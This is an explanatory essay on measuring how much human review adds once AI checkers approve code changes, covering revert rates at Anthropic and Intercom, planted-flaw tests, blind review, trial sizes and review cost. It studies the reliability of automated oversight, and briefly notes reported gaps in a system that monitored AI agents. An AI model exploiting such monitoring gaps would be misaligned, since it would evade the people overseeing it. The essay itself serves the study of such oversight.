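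### What a falling revert rate can hide

Wang reports that the number of changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled from June to September, while the share the team reverted fell by more than 40%. This is the best evidence Anthropic has published that it could reduce human review without letting many more errors through. A large rise in obvious failures would probably have increased the share of changes reverted.

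A team can revert a smaller share of its changes and still revert more in total. If it merged 1,000 changes in June and reverted 5%, it undid 50. If it merged 2,000 in September and reverted 3%, it undid 60, even though the share fell by 40%.

Reverts also reveal mainly the errors that people notice soon after a change merges. The password-reset feature might work for nearly every customer for weeks before a thief uses it to take over an account. By then, engineers may have built other features on top of it, so they would fix it instead of reverting it, and the error would not be counted as a revert. The company might even record the takeover as fraud rather than a software fault.

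The Claude Code team can fix a fault with a new change or switch off the feature instead of reverting, and AI has made new changes quick to write. If engineers do this more often, the revert rate could fall even if the code contains as many errors as before. The file-access bug that paddo found might not have caused a revert or an incident until someone exploited it.

Weaknesses in automated monitoring can stay hidden. In October 2026, METR reported that outside human investigators had found gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents.

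Incident counts include some problems that don't lead to a revert, but the counts are usually small and vary a lot by chance. A team that averages 10 incidents a month would have 13 or more in about one month in five even if nothing had changed. If cutting human review raised the average from 10 to 13, the team could take many months to notice.

The larger difficulty is that Anthropic's models improved while people were reviewing less. Willison marked the release dates of new models on the company's chart of daily merges. Anthropic released Fable 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 between June and September, and Willison guesses that the stronger models were a key reason for the increase in merges. These models probably also wrote better code and checked it better.

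Suppose the revert rate was 5% in June, and better models would have reduced it to 2% by September if people had kept reviewing as before. If the team cut human review and the rate fell only to 3%, it would still have fallen by 40%, but a third of the September reverts would have come from the cut in human review. The published figures are as consistent with this scenario as with one in which human review had been adding nothing. A company might still reasonably accept some extra reverts to save its engineers' time.

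### Results at other companies

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, has also let AI approve some changes. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now*, an account by another company that has adopted the practice, reports that more than 19% of changes at Intercom merge without a human reviewer. Clinton adds that Intercom doubled its deployments while downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35%, so this downtime fell by about two-thirds per deployment. However, downtime depends on both how many errors reach the service and how fast engineers restore it, so better recovery tools could explain part of the improvement.

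Rewind also repeats Intercom's observation that a person had approved the change behind every past Intercom outage. This shows that human approval doesn't guarantee safety, but not that AI approval is safer. As long as people approve every change, every outage caused by a change will follow a human approval, no matter how good the reviewers are. To show that AI approval is safer, Intercom would need to compare outage rates for similar changes approved by people and by AI.

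Intercom reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its backend, the part of its software that runs on its own servers, compared with 5.39% of human-written ones. This would be a large difference in quality if developers gave AI the same kinds of tasks they did themselves, but they may have kept the difficult changes for themselves.

Data from a wider group of companies look much worse. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani reports figures that Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work, collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. As teams went from low to high AI use, they merged considerably more changes, but incidents per change rose by 243% and the median review took more than five times as long.

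Osmani also co-wrote the Claude Code team's October post, whose results don't necessarily conflict with the Faros figures. The Faros figures date from March 2026, before the models Anthropic was using over the summer, and come from many teams that may not have had anything like the Claude Code team's layers of automated checks. They also measure the effect of using more AI, not of reviewing less.

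In the Faros figures, incidents rose as AI produced more code, even though human review stayed in place. Reviewers may have been overwhelmed, since a longer time from start to finish doesn't necessarily mean anyone spent longer reading. The teams might have had even more incidents without human review. A company that added AI coding tools without changing its review process could therefore see slower reviews and more failures, even while its reviewers were catching errors that nothing else would have.

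## How to measure what human review adds

Better models can also lower the revert rate, so a falling rate doesn't show how much human review contributes. A company could learn more by planting flaws, having people review a random sample of the changes its AI checker has passed, assigning changes at random to human review or none, or tracing escaped errors back to the checks that missed them. Ghanem's protocol, the main published proposal, starts with planted flaws.

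### Planted flaws

Ghanem recommends testing the AI checker on three kinds of output: flawed outputs from the maker, outputs with flaws planted independently of the maker, and similar outputs with no flaws. Comparing the checker's miss rates on the maker's flaws and the planted flaws gives the coincident-failure ratio. The share of flawless outputs that the checker flags is its false-alarm rate.

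Human reviewers can take the same test. Ghanem would also compare how often reviewers overrule the AI with how often the AI is wrong. A reviewer who never overrules a checker that is known to make errors isn't really reviewing.

A company can measure the conditional catch rate only on planted flaws that the AI missed. If the AI misses 2% of planted flaws, the company has to plant 2,500 to get 50 that the AI missed. If a reviewer catches 30 of those 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%.

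Planted flaws also tend to be too easy to catch. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve AI reviewers on hardware designs containing either a bug that an AI had written or a small planted change, such as a swapped operator. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 AI-written bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones. Those figures would give a coincident-failure ratio of about 3, even though the planted changes may just have been more visible. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a score that combines missed bugs and false alarms fell by 92% when AI reviewers moved from a benchmark with planted bugs to one with only real bugs. A company that relies on planted flaws may therefore underestimate how many errors its AI checker leaves for people to find.

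Repeating a test on the same few flaws adds little evidence. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, ran several AI review systems three times on each of eight cases. One system found the planted flaw in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap this large less than 2% of the time. But the three runs on a case usually gave the same result, and after Kwon allowed for this, the figure rose to about 6%.

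*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people detected fewer targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. A test session full of flaws will therefore overstate a reviewer's everyday catch rate. Many airports avoid this by inserting fictional threats into X-ray images of real baggage during normal work. However, in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) point out that some of these images look unrealistic. Code reviewers could likewise learn to recognise planted flaws.

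### Blind review of changes the AI has passed

Ghanem's protocol requires someone to know which of the maker's own outputs are flawed. If nobody has found the flaw in an output, the company counts that output as sound, and the ratio comes out too low. One way to look for these flaws is to have people review a random sample of changes that the AI checker has passed, without showing them its verdict. Someone then investigates each problem they report, which gives the number of confirmed catches per change reviewed.

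That number can still be misleading, because reviewers who know they are in a study may read more carefully than usual. The company should also mix in some changes that the AI rejected, so that reviewers can't guess its verdict, and leave those changes out of the count.

Finding no flaws doesn't mean there are none. If 0.1% of the changes are flawed, a random sample of 3,000 still has about a 5% chance of containing no flaws. More generally, if a perfect reviewer finds nothing in n changes, the 95% upper bound on the flaw rate is about

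3 / n

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial.

Real reviewers miss things, so they need a larger sample. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, give the formula that vets use when they test cattle with an imperfect test. If a share p of the changes is flawed and the reviewer catches a share s of the flaws, the chance of finding at least one in n changes is

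1 − (1 − p × s)ⁿ

The table shows how many reviews without a catch are needed to conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.1% of the changes are flawed. The 17% conditional catch rate comes from the earlier example, where the person's misses had a correlation of 0.2 with the AI's.

| Reviewer's catch rate on flaws the AI missed | Reviews needed | Hours at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | about 3,000 | 750 |
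| 60% | about 5,000 | 1,250 |
| 17% | about 17,600 | 4,400 |

These figures assume that the changes are unrelated. If the sample contains groups of changes from the same features, one misunderstanding can affect a whole group. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* corrects for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (b − 1)r, where b is the group size and r is the correlation within groups. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the sample increases from 3,000 reviews to 8,400.

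### The reviewer's unknown catch rate

This calculation is circular. The company needs to know the reviewer's catch rate on flaws the AI missed, but to measure that, it needs a collection of such flaws, including ones the reviewer would miss. If it assumes a 60% catch rate but the true rate is 17%, 5,000 reviews that find no flaws show only that the flaw rate is below about 0.35%.

A second reviewer can help estimate how many flaws the first one missed. Suppose two people separately review the same sample, each finds six flaws, and four of those are the same. If their misses are independent, each caught about two-thirds of the flaws, and the sample contained nine. But if the sample also contained ten flaws that neither person could have recognised, the calculation would still give nine, and each person would actually have caught 32%. Gorbett and colleagues point out that estimates of AI models'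 error rates based on how often the models agree usually fail for the same reason.

The company therefore needs evidence from outside the review, such as tests of the running program, a specialist's longer investigation or faults customers later reported. None of these finds every flaw, but each may expose some that two human reviewers would both miss.

### Using AI to reduce the number of trusted labels

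Trusted labels are expensive, so a company might have an AI judge label most outputs and use a smaller trusted set to correct the judge's bias. Suppose the judge calls 2% of 100,000 outputs flawed. In another 1,000 outputs with trusted labels, it calls 20 flawed when 30 are. The corrected estimate is 3%. The judge can label another million outputs cheaply, but the correction will still depend on the 1,000 trusted labels.

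Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how much this approach can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones, no unbiased method can reduce the number of trusted labels by more than a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

They also proved that ρ² is at most one half when the judge is correct no more often than the model it evaluates. An estimate that would need 2,000 trusted labels without the judge therefore needs at least 1,000 with it.

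A judge can be right most of the time and still be almost useless. If 95% of a maker's changes are sound, a judge that approves all of them is right 95% of the time but gives no information about which are flawed.

The limit is especially severe for changes that an AI checker has already passed. In the earlier cost example, where the checker misses 5% of flaws, about 99.7% of the changes it passes are sound. The checker's own verdicts can't help, because it approved every change in the sample. A second AI judge would have to be right more than 99.7% of the time to cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. Adding more judges may not help much, since Kohli's panel of nine was worth only about two independent votes.

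A much stronger judge can save more. One that makes a fifth as many mistakes as the evaluated model raises the maximum saving from a factor of 2 to 10. The factor-of-2 limit can also fail when judging an output is much easier than producing it. In tests on multiple-choice questions with simple right-or-wrong verdicts, Dorner and colleagues found possible savings above a factor of 2 only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. A company also needs trusted labels to show that its judge is strong enough.

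The proof covers only unbiased methods. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept a little bias for a steadier estimate by restricting the judge's error rates to a range that the trusted labels support. Their best version reduced the average squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. It helped most when there were few trusted labels, but it still needed some.

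Human labels are therefore valuable only if they are more reliable than the AI's. Dorner and colleagues note that the same limit applies to poorly instructed crowdworkers. A hurried reviewer who misses 40% of flaws is also an imperfect judge, so the reference labels should come from specialists with enough time, or from tests that settle the question.

### Random assignment

A company can measure the effect of human review directly by randomly choosing which AI-approved changes a person reviews, then comparing how many errors get through in each group. This measures the whole effect of review, including any errors that reviewers introduce.

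A comparison isn't fair if engineers choose which group they are in. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes a company that let engineers review some of their own code changes with AI help. It tracked defects and reverts, but only certain changes were eligible and early users had opted in, so the paper doesn't treat the results as causal. Random assignment is possible in everyday work, though. For *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), researchers ran randomised trials of suggested code fixes during real reviews, but they measured review time rather than the errors that review missed.

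Escapes are harder to study because they are rare. If a is the share of changes with an escaped error when nobody reviews them, and b is the share with review, the standard formula for the number of changes needed in each group is

7.84 × (a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)) / (a − b)²

If 5% of changes are flawed, the AI misses 5% of those flaws and a person catches 60% of the ones it misses, then flaws get through in 0.25% of changes with AI review alone (a) and 0.1% when a person also reviews them (b). Each group needs about 12,200 changes for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the AI misses only 0.5% of flaws, each group needs about 122,000 changes, and human review of one group takes about 30,500 hours at 15 minutes per change.

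Those numbers hold only if the company eventually discovers every escape. If it discovers only half, it needs twice as many changes. A trial that is too small may show no significant difference even when review prevents serious errors. To show that dropping review is safe, the company should decide in advance how many extra escapes it would accept, then run a trial large enough to rule out more than that.

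The two groups can also affect each other. Authors may take more care if they know a person might review their work, and a reviewer may notice a flaw in nearby code from the other group. Assigning whole projects instead of single changes reduces this problem but requires a larger sample. A company may refuse to skip human review for its most sensitive code, in which case the trial won't measure what review adds there.

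The same method could test two of Ghanem's predictions. One is that people miss more of the maker's flaws when they see the AI's verdict first. The other is that, when there are many changes, carefully auditing a sample catches more errors than having people approve each one.

### Tracing escaped errors

When an error reaches customers, a company can check which reviewers and tools examined the change and why they missed it. These real errors include kinds that nobody had thought to plant in a test. According to *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, company reports from 2022 attributed 30% of severe incidents (those with losses above $350,000) to basic faults that inadequate review had let through.

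But an error can look obvious once someone knows where it is. To find out whether people would have caught it, the company can mix the original change in with ordinary ones and give them all to reviewers who haven't heard about the incident. If the AI checker missed the error and no person had reviewed the change, the share of reviewers who catch the error is a conditional catch rate for it.

Traced errors are also unrepresentative, because they include only those that someone noticed. In *PROBE* (2026), coding agents found many bugs that the software's maintainers hadn't fixed, and a panel of language models rated most of them valid. The agents reported more local mistakes, such as wrong arithmetic, while the maintainers' fixes more often concerned incomplete handling of inputs. A company that scored its AI checker only on errors people had already noticed could miss this difference. Like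 Anthropic's past incidents, traced errors also can't show how many others human review prevented.

### When a review pays for itself

On error detection alone, reviewing a change is worthwhile if

flaw rate × AI miss rate × conditional catch rate × harm per escape > cost of the review

Meletis and colleagues describe similar reasoning in animal-disease surveillance, where the best programme minimises the cost of testing plus the expected cost of missed infections. They warn that the cost of an undetected outbreak is hard to predict. The cost of missing a serious software flaw is also hard to predict.

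The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Internal sales dashboard | Password-reset code |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw rate | 5% | 5% |
| AI miss rate | 1% | 1% |
| Conditional catch rate | 40% | 40% |
| Harm per escape | $2,000 | $350,000 |
| Expected saving per review | $0.40 | $70 |
| Cost of a review | $25 | $25 |

In both cases, a person catches something the AI missed about once in 5,000 reviews. At that rate, human review is worth paying for on the password-reset code but not on the dashboard. If the conditional catch rate for the password-reset code were 10% instead of 40%, the expected saving would fall to $17.50 and the review would no longer be worth its cost.

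The first three factors multiplied together give the share of changes in which a person catches a flaw the AI missed, so the company can measure that share instead of each factor. Blind review measures it almost directly, since nearly all changes pass the AI checker. Five confirmed catches in 3,000 reviews would make the share one in 600, however many flaws the reviewers missed. The company needs the reviewers' catch rate to estimate how many flaws remain, but not to decide whether the reviews are worth doing.

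Suppose the reviewers catch nothing in 3,000 changes. By the rule of three, the share of reviews that catch something is probably below 0.1%, so a $25 review can pay for itself only if an escape costs more than $25,000. An escape in the dashboard costs less than that, so reviewing its changes doesn't pay. For the password-reset code, a review could still save up to $350 on average. Showing that review doesn't pay there would take about 42,000 reviews without a catch, and few companies will ever change their password-reset code that many times.
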